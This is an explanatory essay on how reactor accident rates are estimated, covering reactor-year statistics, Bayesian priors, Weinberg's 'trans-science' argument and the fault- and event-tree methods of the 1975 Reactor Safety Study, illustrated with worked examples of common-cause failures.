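# Estimating the risk of accidents too rare to test: nuclear reactors and the lessons for AI

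## Reactor accidents and the arithmetic of rare events

A nuclear power reactor splits uranium or plutonium atoms to make heat, which the plant turns into electricity. In the worst accidents, the fuel overheats, melts and releases radioactive material. Few reactors have had such an accident, and designers aim for rates too low to confirm by running a reactor and watching. Since the 1970s, engineers have mostly calculated the rate instead, using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which works out the probability of an accident from the probabilities of the smaller failures that lead to it. People have disagreed for about as long over how far to trust the results.

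### Why a stopped reactor still needs cooling

An operator can stop the chain reaction within seconds by driving control rods into the core, but the core goes on producing heat. Splitting an atom leaves smaller atoms, called fission products, many of which are radioactive and give off "decay heat" as they decay. Once the fire in a coal plant is out, the only heat left is what the metal already holds.

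According to *Decay Heat* (1992), a chapter of a U.S. Department of Energy training handbook, a reactor gives off roughly 7 percent of its earlier power just after shutdown, about 2 percent an hour later and 1 percent within a day. Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer writing for the public, gives nearly the same figures. A reactor that was producing 1,000 megawatts of heat would therefore give off 70 megawatts at first and 10 the next day, which is still enough to boil away about 16 tonnes of water an hour. A large modern plant that sells 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, so its figures would be roughly three times as high.

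After the first day the decline slows, and decay heat stays significant for weeks or months. The core holds hundreds of kinds of radioactive atom, each with its own half-life (the time in which half of it decays). The short-lived kinds go first and the long-lived ones leave a long tail. One exercise in the handbook shows how easily a simplification loses that tail. It takes a reactor that was running at 120 megawatts, assumes a single half-life of one hour for the whole core, and arrives at about 2 kilowatts after twelve hours. By the handbook's own rule of thumb the core would still be producing more than a megawatt, several hundred times as much. (The Department does call the single half-life a rough approximation.)

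If nothing carries this heat away, the fuel gets hotter until it melts. Core damage, or core melt, means overheating that destroys or melts the reactor's fuel, whether or not any radioactivity escapes. Some writers use "core melt" only for the worse cases.

Plants have several layers of defence against overheating after a reactor shuts down. After an ordinary shutdown, the normal cooling equipment usually keeps running, and in many designs water will circulate through the core even with the pumps off, because hot water rises. The heat typically ends up in a river, a lake or the sea. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has a chapter on this body of water, *Ultimate Heat Sink*, in its review plan. If a pipe breaks or the normal loop fails, emergency systems inject cold water into the core from a separate reserve. Pumps need electricity, so plants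 also keep diesel generators and batteries in case the grid fails.

Designers duplicate much of this equipment, but a second unit is a backup only if one unit can do the job alone. In another of the handbook's exercises, a crew wants to take one of two heat exchangers out of service for maintenance three days after a shutdown. The crew briefly switches both off, measures how fast the coolant warms, and calculates that the core is producing 15,360 British thermal units an hour. Each exchanger can remove only 12,000 an hour, so the plant needs both that day and has no spare.

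The containment building is the last layer, a thick shell of steel or reinforced concrete around the reactor and its cooling pipes. It is there to hold in steam and radioactive gas if the other layers fail to protect the core. It largely did so at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, where about half the core melted. Designers size all these defences against a list of postulated accidents called design-basis accidents. They do not expect any of these to happen during the life of a given plant, but the plant must be able to go through them without serious harm to people outside. In a severe accident, which goes beyond this list, several systems fail, the core is damaged, and in the worst case the molten fuel and its gases also get through the containment.

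### Counting in reactor-years

Accident rates are measured per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. Ten reactors running for three years make thirty reactor-years, as does one reactor running for thirty years. The most common rate is the core damage frequency, the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor-year. The NRC, in its glossary entry *Core damage frequency*, ties this likelihood to "the way a reactor is designed and operated", so changing how a plant is run can change its rate even if the hardware stays the same.

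An accident rate of 10^-5 per reactor-year means an average of one accident every 100,000 reactor-years. A world with about 400 reactors accumulates that many reactor-years in 250 years.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose that accidents happen at a rate r per reactor-year, and that the reactors run for T reactor-years in all. Cut that time into n short slices. The chance of an accident in any one slice is about rT/n, so the chance of getting through it safely is 1 − rT/n. To get through the whole period the reactors must get through every slice, and if the slices are independent the chances multiply:

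(1 − rT/n)^n

As the slices get shorter and n grows, this expression approaches e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. This limit is the chance of no accident in T reactor-years.

The physicist Alvin Weinberg applied this reasoning in *Science and Its Limits* in the mid-1980s. Light-water reactors, the most common type, had run for about 1,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melt. If the true rate had been one core melt per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in that time would have been e^(−1.5), or 22 percent. Weinberg concluded with 78 percent confidence that the rate was lower.

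The usual 95 percent upper bound is the accident rate r at which T reactor-years would pass without an accident only one time in twenty. Setting e^(−rT) equal to 0.05 gives rT = ln 20 = 2.996, or about 3. So T accident-free reactor-years support, with 95 percent confidence, the claim that the rate is no higher than about 3/T. In his forecast, for example, Weinberg supposed that 500 light-water reactors ran until 2000 with no further core melt. Those 15 years would add 7,500 reactor-years to the 1,500 already accumulated, for a total of 9,000, and he put the bound at 1 in 3,000 per reactor-year.

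Here, 95 percent confidence means that if the true rate were above 3/T, fewer than one record in twenty would be free of accidents. To say there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 3/T, one would also need a view of how likely different rates were before the record began.

A designer who claims a rate of 10^-5 per reactor-year needs about 300,000 accident-free reactor-years (3 divided by 10^-5) to support the claim. If one accident occurs, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7, and the requirement rises to about 474,000 reactor-years.

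The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, keeps a database of the world's power reactors. On 17 January 2026 the IAEA put the worldwide total for all reactor types at 20,551 reactor-years, with 415 reactors in operation and 23 in suspended operation. By 17 July the IAEA's *Age Distribution* listed 417 operating reactors. The World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database*, an industry list, has 443 "operable" reactors, close to the IAEA's two categories combined. The designer therefore needs nearly fifteen times all the operating experience gathered since the first power reactors. At the present fleet size, the waiting times are as follows.

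| Claimed rate per reactor-year | Accident-free reactor-years needed | Time for 417 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | 7 years |
| 10^-4 | 30,000 | 72 years |
| 10^-5 | 300,000 | 720 years |
| 10^-6 | 3,000,000 | 7,200 years |

Weinberg had made much the same point in 1972 with an imaginary test of a thousand reactors. Even if no accident had occurred in all 20,551 reactor-years, the record could not have bounded the accident rate below about 1 in 6,900 per reactor-year. Accidents did occur, though analysts disagree about which ones to count.

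A record of this length is also little help in telling a good reactor from a very good one. If the true accident rate is 10^-5 per reactor-year, the chance of 20,551 reactor-years without an accident is 81 percent, and if the rate is 10^-6, the chance is 98 percent. A clean record would therefore give almost no reason to prefer one figure to the other, even though a reactor with the lower rate is ten times as safe.

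### Starting from a prior

Analysts can use Bayesian statistics to estimate accident rates from so little data. They start with a probability distribution over the possible rates, called the prior, and revise it as new data arrive. A gamma distribution with parameters *a* and *b* is a convenient prior for accident rates. Its average is *a*/*b*, and using it is like having already seen *a* accidents in *b* reactor-years.

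The revision is short enough to write out. The prior gives each rate r a weight proportional to r^(a−1) × e^(−br). The chance of seeing k accidents in T reactor-years, if the rate is r, is proportional to r^k × e^(−rT). Multiplying the two gives r^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+T)r), which is a gamma distribution again, with a + k in place of a and b + T in place of b. The new average estimate is

rate = (a + k)/(b + T)

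Where events are common enough to count, the prior can come from experience. NRC training slides give the example of loss of offsite power, when a plant's connection to the grid fails. The prior has a = 1.58 and b = 43.96 reactor-critical-years (years during which the chain reaction is running), an average of one loss in about 28 years. If a plant runs for ten such years without losing the grid, its estimate falls from 0.036 a year to 0.029. If it loses the grid once in that time, the estimate rises to 0.048. Ten years of data shift the estimate noticeably because b is only 44.

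There are far fewer core damage events to learn from. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report for the NRC, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) attribute much of the regulator's uncertainty to the lack of data on rare events and to the differences among plants. Someone still has to choose a and b despite the sparse data.

Imagine two engineers. The first trusts the design calculations and sets a = 1 and b = 100,000, which gives an average of 1 accident per 100,000 reactor-years. The second is more sceptical and sets a = 1 and b = 1,000, which gives an average a hundred times as high. The next table shows how their estimates, in accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, change as an accident-free record grows.

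| Accident-free reactor-years | First engineer | Second engineer | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,500 | 0.99 | 40 | 41 |
| 20,551 | 0.83 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 300,000 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.3 |

After 1,500 reactor-years, the length of Weinberg's record, the first engineer's estimate has hardly changed, and the two estimates still differ by a factor of about 40. Nearly all of that gap comes from what the engineers believed beforehand. They nearly agree only after around 300,000 reactor-years, the same amount of experience that the 3/T rule required. An accident would not bring them into agreement either. One accident in the first 1,500 reactor-years would double the first engineer's estimate to 2 in 100,000, but it would lower the second's from 100 in 100,000 to 80, because the second engineer had expected one and a half accidents in that time.

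A neutral prior does not avoid the problem, because statisticians have more than one standard choice. One treats every rate as equally likely (a = 1, b = 0). After a clean record, it puts 95 percent of the probability below 3/T, which is the same bound as the earlier rule, but now as a statement about the rate itself. Another, the Jeffreys prior (a = 1/2, b = 0), gives an average estimate half as large from the same record. Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav (2018), in conference slides on American reactor failure data, call the selection of a prior "a fundamental problem of Bayesian inference". The analyst has to turn observations, such as failures and hours of running, into a belief about a failure rate that nobody can observe.

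### What the formulas assume

Both methods treat r as a single number that stays the same over time, so a reactor carries the same risk in its first year as in its fiftieth, and a year of operation in 1970 is as good a guide to the present as a year in 2025. Much of the world total of 20,551 reactor-years is old experience. By the IAEA's table of ages, more than half of the 417 operating reactors are at least 39 years old. The ages of all 417 add up to about 13,900 years, or about two-thirds of the total, and most of the rest comes from plants that have since closed.

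Adding up reactor-years across the world also assumes that the plants are similar, so that a safe year at one is evidence about another. If the plants have different accident rates, 3/T is still a valid bound on the average rate over the record, because the chance of no accident anywhere depends on the sum of the plants' expected numbers of accidents. But it no longer bounds the rate at any particular plant, and it gives no bound for a new design.

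The last assumption is independence, which justifies multiplying together the chances for the separate slices of time. An accident at one reactor must not change the chance of an accident at another. If a single flood could disable two reactors on the same site, the chance that both go the year without an accident would not be the product of their separate chances.

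## 1957–1972: Weinberg's claim that the accident rate cannot be tested

American regulators licensed the first commercial reactors without calculating how often accidents would happen. At first they relied on keeping reactors far from people. In 1950 a safety committee of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then promoted and regulated nuclear power, proposed an empty zone around every reactor. *Making the accident hypothetical*, Goumri's history of early reactor safety, gives the zone's radius as 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power. With the radius in miles and the power in kilowatts, a modern plant that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat would need about 17 miles of empty land in every direction. Utilities wanted to build closer to their customers, and in the mid-1950s the committee began to make exceptions for plants whose design would contain the radioactivity.

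### The worst accident that seemed credible

The AEC then had to decide how bad an accident a plant should be able to contain. Under 1961 guidelines, a designer had to work out the plant's "maximum credible accident" and show that it would expose people outside to no more than a set dose of radiation. David Okrent, a physicist on the AEC's advisory committee, explained that regulators generally considered an accident credible if one equipment failure or one operator's mistake could cause it. Each further independent failure it needed made it less credible, and one suggestion was to treat an accident that needed more than three or four as incredible.

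The number of failures an accident requires is a poor guide to its probability. Two independent failures that each happen one time in ten will happen together one time in a hundred, a hundred times as often as a single failure that happens one time in ten thousand.

Clifford Beck, the AEC physicist who led the work on the guidelines, told a nuclear congress in Rome in 1959 that it was "inherently impossible to give an objective definition" of a credible accident. He added that nobody could be entirely sure of having examined every potential accident. This second difficulty is now called the completeness problem, because an analyst cannot show that a list of routes to an accident is complete.

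### WASH-740 and its unpublished update

In 1957 Congress was considering a law to insure reactor owners against claims too large for private insurers, and it wanted to know how likely a major accident was and how much harm one could do. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory answered with a report known as WASH-740. In their worst case, an accident would cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage (Walker 1992, *Containing the Atom*).

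They had only educated guesses for the probability, ranging from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor-year. If 1,000 reactors were running and every accident was the worst case, the first guess would mean an average of 34 deaths a year, and the second an average of one death about every 300 years. The AEC conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of the probability (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

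The AEC began an update in 1964. Reactors had grown, so they held more radioactive material, and one estimate of the deaths reached 45,000. The Brookhaven team declined to estimate the probability because it had too little data. The AEC turned to a contractor, the Planning Research Corporation, which looked at 1,500 reactor-years of American operation and was 95 percent certain that the rate of catastrophes was at most 1 in 500 per reactor-year. The 3/T rule gives the same bound for 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe (3 divided by 1,500). A second estimate, which combined failure data with expert judgement, put the rate between 10^-8 and 10^-16. The operating record could not rule out either estimate, though even the top of the second range was 200,000 times lower than 1 in 500.

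Beck drafted the update's discussion of probability in 1965. According to Walker, Beck thought a dangerous accident very unlikely but acknowledged that the data were too limited for a reliable estimate. He also noted hundreds of minor incidents over the previous seven years, including cracks and corrosion that in several cases could have led to something serious.

The AEC never published the update. Instead, its chairman sent Congress a two-page letter saying that a major accident was highly improbable but could do substantially more damage than the 1957 report had estimated. John Palfrey, an AEC commissioner, had at first wanted to publish the update. He pointed out to his colleagues that they were considering reactors in cities while asking Congress to renew the insurance. He said the AEC was in effect calling the risk small enough to impose on large populations but too large for the companies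 to bear.

### Farmer's curve

In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British safety official, proposed to stop sorting accidents into credible and incredible ones. A designer would instead consider the whole range of accidents and estimate each one's frequency and its release of iodine-131, a radioactive isotope that collects in the thyroid. Farmer drew a limit line on a graph of frequency against size of release, which required larger releases to be rarer.

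Suppose the line permits a release of 1,000 units once in 1,000 years and a release of 10,000 units once in 10,000 years. Each then contributes an average of one unit a year. Farmer believed that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so he bent the line to make large releases rarer still. If the larger release could happen only once in 50,000 years, it would contribute a fifth of a unit a year. Okrent (1975) wrote the total average release per year as

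R = ∫ c g(c) dc

where c is the size of a release and g(c) dc is the number of releases per year with sizes between c and c + dc.

The proposal gave designers a target for every size of accident, which the credible-accident rule had never done, but it gave them no way to show that they had met it. Beattie (1975) calculated the highest risk to any one person from a reactor that kept to Farmer's line and suggested that it would be negligible, but he had to assume that a reactor could be made to keep to the line. The permitted frequencies for the largest releases were too low to check by observing reactors. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, doubted that probability methods could yet give "adequate assurance that all failure modes are indeed considered".

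### Emergency cooling and the LOFT reactor

Regulators could accept such doubts as long as they trusted the containment building to hold in any accident. They lost that trust in 1966, when AEC advisers reviewing two large new plants realised that a molten core might melt through its steel vessel and then breach the containment. An AEC task force endorsed the industry's answer, which was to give plants so much emergency cooling that a meltdown would not be credible. The AEC also moved its safety research away from the behaviour of molten cores and towards tests of emergency cooling. Alvin Weinberg, who directed the AEC's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later said that reactor safety had become "probabilistic" at this point. Engineers now had to argue that a severe accident was very unlikely, because they could no longer claim that it would do no harm outside the plant.

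Much now depended on whether emergency cooling worked. It has to cool the fuel quickly after a large pipe break, partly because the fuel sits in zirconium-alloy tubes, which react with water and release more heat. Experiments in Idaho suggested that above about 1,205°C this reaction could lead to an uncontrollable meltdown.

The AEC was building a small reactor in Idaho for the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), in which engineers would let the coolant out to see whether the emergency water kept the fuel cool. Smaller preparatory experiments raised doubts about the cooling, but other experts disputed the experiments. In January 1972 the AEC opened public hearings on the requirements for emergency cooling systems. Opponents accused the AEC of stifling a witness from its own staff who disagreed with its position.

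To see what a test like LOFT can settle, it helps to split the rate of core damage from a broken pipe into two factors:

rate of core damage = (rate of pipe breaks) × (chance that cooling fails after a break)

LOFT's engineers caused the break themselves, so its tests could provide no evidence about the first factor. They could provide good evidence about one part of the second, because a cooling system whose layout makes the water miss the core will fail nearly every time, and a handful of tests can find the fault.

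Cooling can also fail by chance, because a pump does not start or a maintenance crew has left a valve shut. By the 3/T rule, about 300 tests without a failure would be needed to show that such failures happen less than one time in a hundred. Even then, the tests would cover only LOFT's pumps and crew, not those of other reactors.

The size of the test vessel also matters. A half-scale vessel has a quarter of the wall area and an eighth of the volume, so each litre of water touches twice as much hot metal and boils away differently. Engineers need a theory of the flow to apply the result to a full-sized plant, and experts can dispute that theory.

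### Science and trans-science

Weinberg thought people in these disputes were confusing questions science can answer with questions that can be stated in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. In *Science and trans-science*, Weinberg (1972) called the second kind "trans-scientific". His first example was the genetic effect of low doses of radiation. A dose of 30 roentgens of X-rays doubles the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit for the public at the time, should raise the rate by half a percent. Confirming so small a rise with 95 percent confidence would take about 8 billion mice.

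His second example was the catastrophic reactor accident. Analysts draw trees of possible accidents, in which each branch starts with the failure of some component. They often know how reliable the components are, because they have tested many of them. Combining these figures may give an accident probability of around 10^-7 per reactor-year. Weinberg called such results "obviously suspect" because the number is so small and because nobody can prove that the trees include every way of failing. A direct check would take about 1,000 reactors running for 10,000 years. The question is therefore trans-scientific, but only for practical reasons, since ordinary scientific methods would answer it with enough time and money.

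Weinberg's two reasons for suspicion are connected. The calculated rate is a sum over the routes to an accident that the analysts have listed, while the true rate also includes the routes they have missed. Suppose they miss one route with a rate of 10^-6 per reactor-year. If the listed routes add up to 10^-4, the true rate is 1 percent higher than the calculated one. If they add up to 10^-7, the true rate is eleven times the calculated one. So the lower the calculated rate, the more its accuracy depends on the list being complete, which better data on pumps and valves cannot ensure.

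Weinberg did not calculate what his imaginary test would show. The test would cover 10 million reactor-years, and the chance of completing it without an accident is again e^(−rT).

| True rate per reactor-year | Accidents expected | Chance of no accident |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-8 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10^-7 | 1 | 37% |
| 3 × 10^-7 | 3 | 5% |
| 10^-6 | 10 | 0.005% |

Even this test would be too short to confirm a rate of 10^-7. If no accident happened, the 95 percent upper bound would be 3 × 10^-7, and the thousand reactors would have to run for 30,000 years without an accident to lower it to 10^-7. The test would, however, almost certainly show an error if the calculated rate were ten times too low. Today's 417 reactors would need about 24,000 years to complete the test.

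Weinberg thought some questions about reactor safety were scientific and had clear answers. One was what would happen if all the safety rods, which stop the chain reaction, failed in a boiling-water reactor just as the turbine tripped. Everyone agreed that catastrophe would follow unless the plant had some other protection. But qualified experts disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail together, and Weinberg called that question trans-scientific.

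In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's advisory committee, estimated that automatic shutdown would fail about once in a thousand attempts. But General Electric, which made boiling-water reactors, put the odds of an accident of this kind at less than one in 400 trillion, a figure that Hanauer called "nonsense".

A calculation can easily produce odds like General Electric's. If five independent shutdown channels each fail one time in a thousand, all five will fail together one time in 10^15. But if a shared manufacturing defect disables all five one time in 10,000, the chance of total failure rises to about one in 10,000. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several parts that were counted as independent backups. Epler had allowed for such causes, and a defect of this sort had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

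Wellock writes that this dispute led the AEC's staff to set informal goals of 10^-6 for major accidents overall and 10^-7 for any single type. He notes that verifying them would have taken generations of operating experience.

Weinberg wanted scientists to say plainly where their knowledge stopped and to leave the remaining questions to public hearings and politics. He expected the public to exaggerate some dangers, but he thought public debate had made American reactors safer. Soviet engineers, who faced no such debate, had until recently built pressurised-water reactors without containment shells.

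### Waiting for the evidence

A letter in *Minerva*, titled *Science and Trans-Science* like Weinberg's paper, objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. Much of what people want to know about reactors belongs to the second group. For instance, reactors worldwide have since run long enough to check a claimed accident rate of 10^-3 per reactor-year.

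By the mid-1980s Weinberg largely agreed. In *Science and Its Limits: The Regulator's Dilemma*, he wrote that the 1,500 reactor-years without an accident since Three Mile Island gave him 78 percent confidence that the accident rate was below 10^-3 per reactor-year. He drew the general lesson that time "annihilates uncertainty" about how often accidents happen.

Weinberg applied the same reasoning to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full calculation of the core-melt rate. The study's director, Norman Rasmussen, thought the true rate might be as high as 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year. Weinberg said that the record already gave about 50 percent confidence that the rate was no higher than this, and that the confidence would rise to 95 percent if there were no core melt before 2000. The 50 percent figure is right, since 1 − e^(−0.75) is 53 percent. But 95 percent is too low, because his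 own forecast of 9,000 reactor-years by 2000 gives 1 − e^(−4.5), or nearly 99 percent.

His choice of starting point matters more. He began the count just after Three Mile Island, which excluded that accident. By his own figures, light-water reactors had run for only 700 reactor-years before it. Including those years gives one core melt in 2,200 reactor-years. At a rate of 10^-3 per reactor-year, the chance of seeing one or none is 35 percent, so confidence that the rate is below 10^-3 drops from 78 percent to 65 percent.

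There is a reasonable case for starting afresh. Weinberg remarked that the Three Mile Island reactor differed from those that Rasmussen had studied, which could mostly explain why the accident came so much earlier than the calculated rate suggested. Plants also change after an accident. But anyone who discounts a meltdown because plants differ should also discount safe years at plants unlike the one in question.

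This limits how much we can learn by waiting. Suppose that 500 similar reactors run for 40 years without an accident before a new design replaces them. That makes 20,000 reactor-years, about as many as the world has accumulated so far, and the count then restarts from zero for the new design. Waiting can therefore test a rate of 10^-3 per reactor-year and perhaps 10^-4, but hardly the 10^-7 of Weinberg's original example.

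Weinberg also did not think that waiting would settle how much harm an accident does. Most of the cancers predicted for a very large release would come from small doses spread over millions of people, and measuring the effect of small doses was the problem that would have required 8 billion mice.

### Where the border lies

In 1987 Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, objected that the border between science and trans-science is itself negotiated. Whoever classifies a question also decides who should answer it, as the quarrel over emergency cooling shows. Weinberg classed the cooling question as a scientific one that experiments and expert criticism could settle, and he worried that public pressure would force a decision too early. If he was right, the matter belonged to the experts, many of whom worked for an agency whose job was also to promote reactors, whereas a trans-scientific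 question would have belonged in the public hearings.

Weinberg had already granted part of this in *Science and Its Limits*. He called the border fuzzy, allowed that it might move towards rarer events as science progressed, and accepted that scientists' values affect their judgement near it. But he rejected the claim of some sociologists that social forces decide scientific results everywhere. He wrote that Soviet and American scientists agreed on how uranium-235 behaves in a reactor, even though they might disagree about missile defence.

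These concessions seem right, and they leave his main argument intact. Whether or not people agree to call the question scientific, they still lack the 10 million reactor-years of evidence needed to answer it. Weinberg advised regulators to recast their questions so that their decisions do not depend on unanswerable ones.

### Reactors that rely on physical law

One way to do this is to change the reactor. In 1972 Weinberg pointed to the dispute over the small amounts of radioactivity that plants release in normal operation. Nobody had settled how harmful such doses were, but engineers had learned to build reactors that emitted at most a hundredth of what the original standards allowed, and much of the dispute had ended.

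By the 1980s he hoped for something similar with accidents. *Science and Its Limits* describes two designs, a light-water reactor by K. Hannerz in Sweden and a gas-cooled one by H. Reutler and G. H. Lohnert in Germany. Both relied on laws of nature for their safety, whereas existing plants needed pumps and valves to work on demand. A hot object loses heat without any machinery, and a small reactor has more surface for its volume than a large one. If the core is small enough, decay heat can escape through the walls before the fuel overheats and is damaged.

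This helps because it replaces a question about how often equipment fails with one about physics. An engineer can switch off every pump on a prototype and measure how hot the fuel gets. The heat will flow in much the same way next time, so a few tests are good evidence of how the reactor will behave, whereas a few successful starts of a diesel generator are little evidence that it will start the thousandth time.

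Weinberg said there was "little doubt" that such reactors would be several orders of magnitude safer than existing ones, perhaps three. If existing plants have a core-melt rate of 10^-4, the new rate would be 10^-7, the figure he had called suspect in 1972. It would be no easier to test for the new reactors than for the old. These reactors rely on the laws of nature to cool the core, but that works only if the plant is still in the condition the designers assumed. An earthquake or a construction mistake could change that condition, and the designers would still have no proof that they had thought of everything else that could change it.

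## 1972–1975: How the Reactor Safety Study calculated the rate

In March 1972, two months into the hearings on emergency cooling, Stephen Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Wellock, the AEC had recruited Rasmussen to estimate how likely a major reactor accident was and how much harm it would do. WASH-740 and its unpublished update had settled neither question.

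Rasmussen's team spent three years, 70 person-years of work and about $4 million on the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known by its report number, WASH-1400. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the study in January 1975, along with the rest of the AEC's regulatory work. The study was meant to give a realistic figure that people could compare with the risks they already faced, whereas earlier studies had deliberately assumed the worst.

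The AEC warned in its instructions of August 1972 that a precise analysis of such rare accidents was probably impossible. Most of the methods came from the Defense Department and NASA, and earlier estimates of how often engineered systems fail had generally been far below the observed rates. Rasmussen reported directly to the commissioners of the AEC, which sponsored the study, and took no other direction from the agency. But his staff director, Saul Levine, and several of the specialists were AEC employees.

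### Two plants for a fleet of a hundred

The team modelled two plants in detail. One was Surry Unit 1 in Virginia, a pressurised-water reactor, which keeps the water in its core under such high pressure that it stays liquid. The other was Peach Bottom Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, a boiling-water reactor, which turns the water to steam in the core. Each was the largest plant of its type that was about to start up. The team then applied the results to the 100 plants it expected to be running in the United States by about 1980.

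According to the *Reactor Safety Study*, this would if anything overstate the fleet's risk, because the AEC had tightened its design rules between 1966, when work on these two designs began, and 1971, when designers started on the hundredth plant. That is reasonable for features that the rules govern, but less reassuring for details of layout and maintenance, which differ from plant to plant and supplied some of the largest risks at Surry.

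### Event trees

The analysis started with initiating events, which are faults or upsets that force the plant to use its safety systems. The team sorted these events into losses of coolant, mostly from broken pipes, and "transients", which were all other events that required the reactor to shut down. For Surry, the team used the following median frequencies.

| Initiating event | Frequency per reactor-year |
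|---|---|
| Coolant leak through a hole wider than 6 inches | 1 in 10,000 |
| Hole of 2 to 6 inches | 3 in 10,000 |
| Hole of half an inch to 2 inches | 1 in 1,000 |
| Reactor vessel bursts | 1 in 10 million |
| Transients of all kinds | about 10 |
| Loss of outside power (one kind of transient) | 0.2 |

An event tree starts with one of these events and branches on whether each safety system works or fails. The study's simplified example starts with a large pipe break, then branches on electric power, emergency cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the containment's air, and the containment itself, in that order. Each either works or fails, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 paths.

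Many of these paths can be eliminated. Nothing else works without electricity, so the eight paths that begin with a power failure reduce to one, which leaves nine. If cooling fails, the core melts and eventually gets through the containment, so those paths don't need to be split by whether the containment holds, which leaves seven.

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, and pruning the tree can greatly change that product. Suppose each of the four systems fails one time in 100. If the failures were independent, all four would fail after one pipe break in 100 million. But a power failure alone disables the other three systems, so all four would fail after one pipe break in 100.

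Rasmussen's team had planned to use only fault trees, which engineers already used for single systems. It added event trees, which business analysts knew as decision trees, because fault trees were poor at representing how several safety systems affect one another.

### Fault trees and minimal combinations

Each branch of an event tree needs a probability, but most safety systems have failed too rarely for anyone to estimate it by counting failures. A fault tree traces a system's failure back to failures of its parts, which engineers have counted.

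The *Reactor Safety Study* illustrates this with the power supply to the safety equipment. The equipment needs alternating current to drive it and direct current for its controls. Losing either counts as a power failure, so the two losses meet at an "OR" gate and their probabilities roughly add. If each supply fails one time in 1,000, the power fails about two times in 1,000. The plant loses alternating current only if the outside grid and its own diesel generators both fail, so these failures meet at an "AND" gate, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent. The analyst keeps tracing each failure to its causes until every branch ends in something with a known failure rate.

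A fault tree may have hundreds of branches, but it reduces to a list of minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to make the system fail. Suppose the plant has two diesel generators that share one fuel tank. Suppose also, for illustration, that the direct current fails one time in 1,000, the grid one time in 100, the tank one time in 1,000, and each generator three times in 100.

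| Minimal combination | Failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| Direct current | 1,000 |
| Grid and fuel tank | 10 |
| Grid and both diesels | 9 |

"Grid, tank and one diesel" is not on the list because losing the grid and the tank is already enough to cause a failure. The total is about 1,019 failures per million, and 98 percent of them come from losing the direct current. Adding a third diesel would therefore remove almost none of the risk.

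Fault trees depend heavily on the people who draw them. The Reactor Safety Study warned that two analysts would probably draw different trees for the same system, and that each would have to decide which failures were too unlikely to follow further. It also acknowledged the completeness problem, which is that it could not prove its trees contained every important path to failure.

### Failure rates for pumps and people

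American commercial plants of these types had run for only about 200 reactor-years, far too few to show how often most parts fail. The team therefore took much of its data from coal and oil plants and chemical works, which use similar pumps and valves for similar jobs. It raised the failure rates for parts that would have to work in radiation or hot steam during an accident.

Borrowed data are rough, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data* (1975), an appendix to the study, explains how the team allowed for this. Rasmussen's team needed a final answer that was accurate only to about a factor of ten, so it gave each part a range of possible failure rates instead of the single accurate value a reliability engineer would want when comparing two designs. The top of the range was usually 10 or 100 times the bottom, and in a few cases 1,000 times. A final answer accurate to about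 a factor of ten is good enough to compare reactors with a hazard thousands of times larger, but it is little use for deciding whether a plant meets a safety target when the margin is only a factor of two.

The trees included human errors as well as broken parts. The appendix lists factors that affect how often people make errors, including stress, training, written instructions, the design of controls and displays, and whether a second person checks the work. In one important case, a pipe break, emergency pumps first inject water from outside the reactor's cooling system, and operators must then realign the system to recirculate water. The team thought this step would fail mainly through human error, and estimated that a large break followed by such a failure would occur about once per million reactor-years.

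Maintenance crews can also disable a system long before anyone needs it. In many of the systems, human causes, including testing and maintenance, contributed more to the chance of failure than the hardware did. These errors are also rarely independent. Suppose a technician forgets to reopen a valve after one test in 100. If errors on two backup valves were independent, both valves would stay shut one time in 10,000. But if one technician uses the same bad checklist for both, and makes the second mistake half the time after making the first, both stay shut one time in 200.

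### Two diesel generators

The estimated risk of a complete loss of power depends heavily on whether failures are assumed to be independent. A hypothetical plant loses grid power an average of 0.1 times a year. It has two diesel generators, either of which can run the cooling pumps, and each fails 3 percent of the times it is needed. If both fail, there is a 20 percent chance that nobody restores power before the core is damaged.

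If the diesels fail independently, both fail 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09 percent of the time, and the rate of core damage is

0.1 × 0.0009 × 0.2 = 1.8 × 10^-5 per reactor-year

or once in about 56,000 reactor-years.

Now suppose that a tenth of each diesel's failures have a cause that disables the other one too, such as contaminated fuel or a faulty part from the same batch. Each diesel still fails 3 percent of the time, so a test of one diesel would show no difference. But 0.3 percent of the time they fail together from the shared cause, and 2.7 percent of the time each fails for reasons of its own. The chance that both are out is now about

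0.003 + (0.027 × 0.027) = 0.003 + 0.00073 = 0.0037

and the rate of core damage rises to 7.5 × 10^-5, once in about 13,000 reactor-years. The rate has quadrupled, and the shared cause accounts for 80 percent of it, although nine in ten failures of each diesel are still independent.

A shared cause can disable both diesels at once, while independent failures disable both only if they happen to coincide. The more reliable each diesel is, the more this difference matters. If each failed 0.3 percent of the time, and a tenth of those failures had a shared cause, that cause would account for about 98 percent of double failures.

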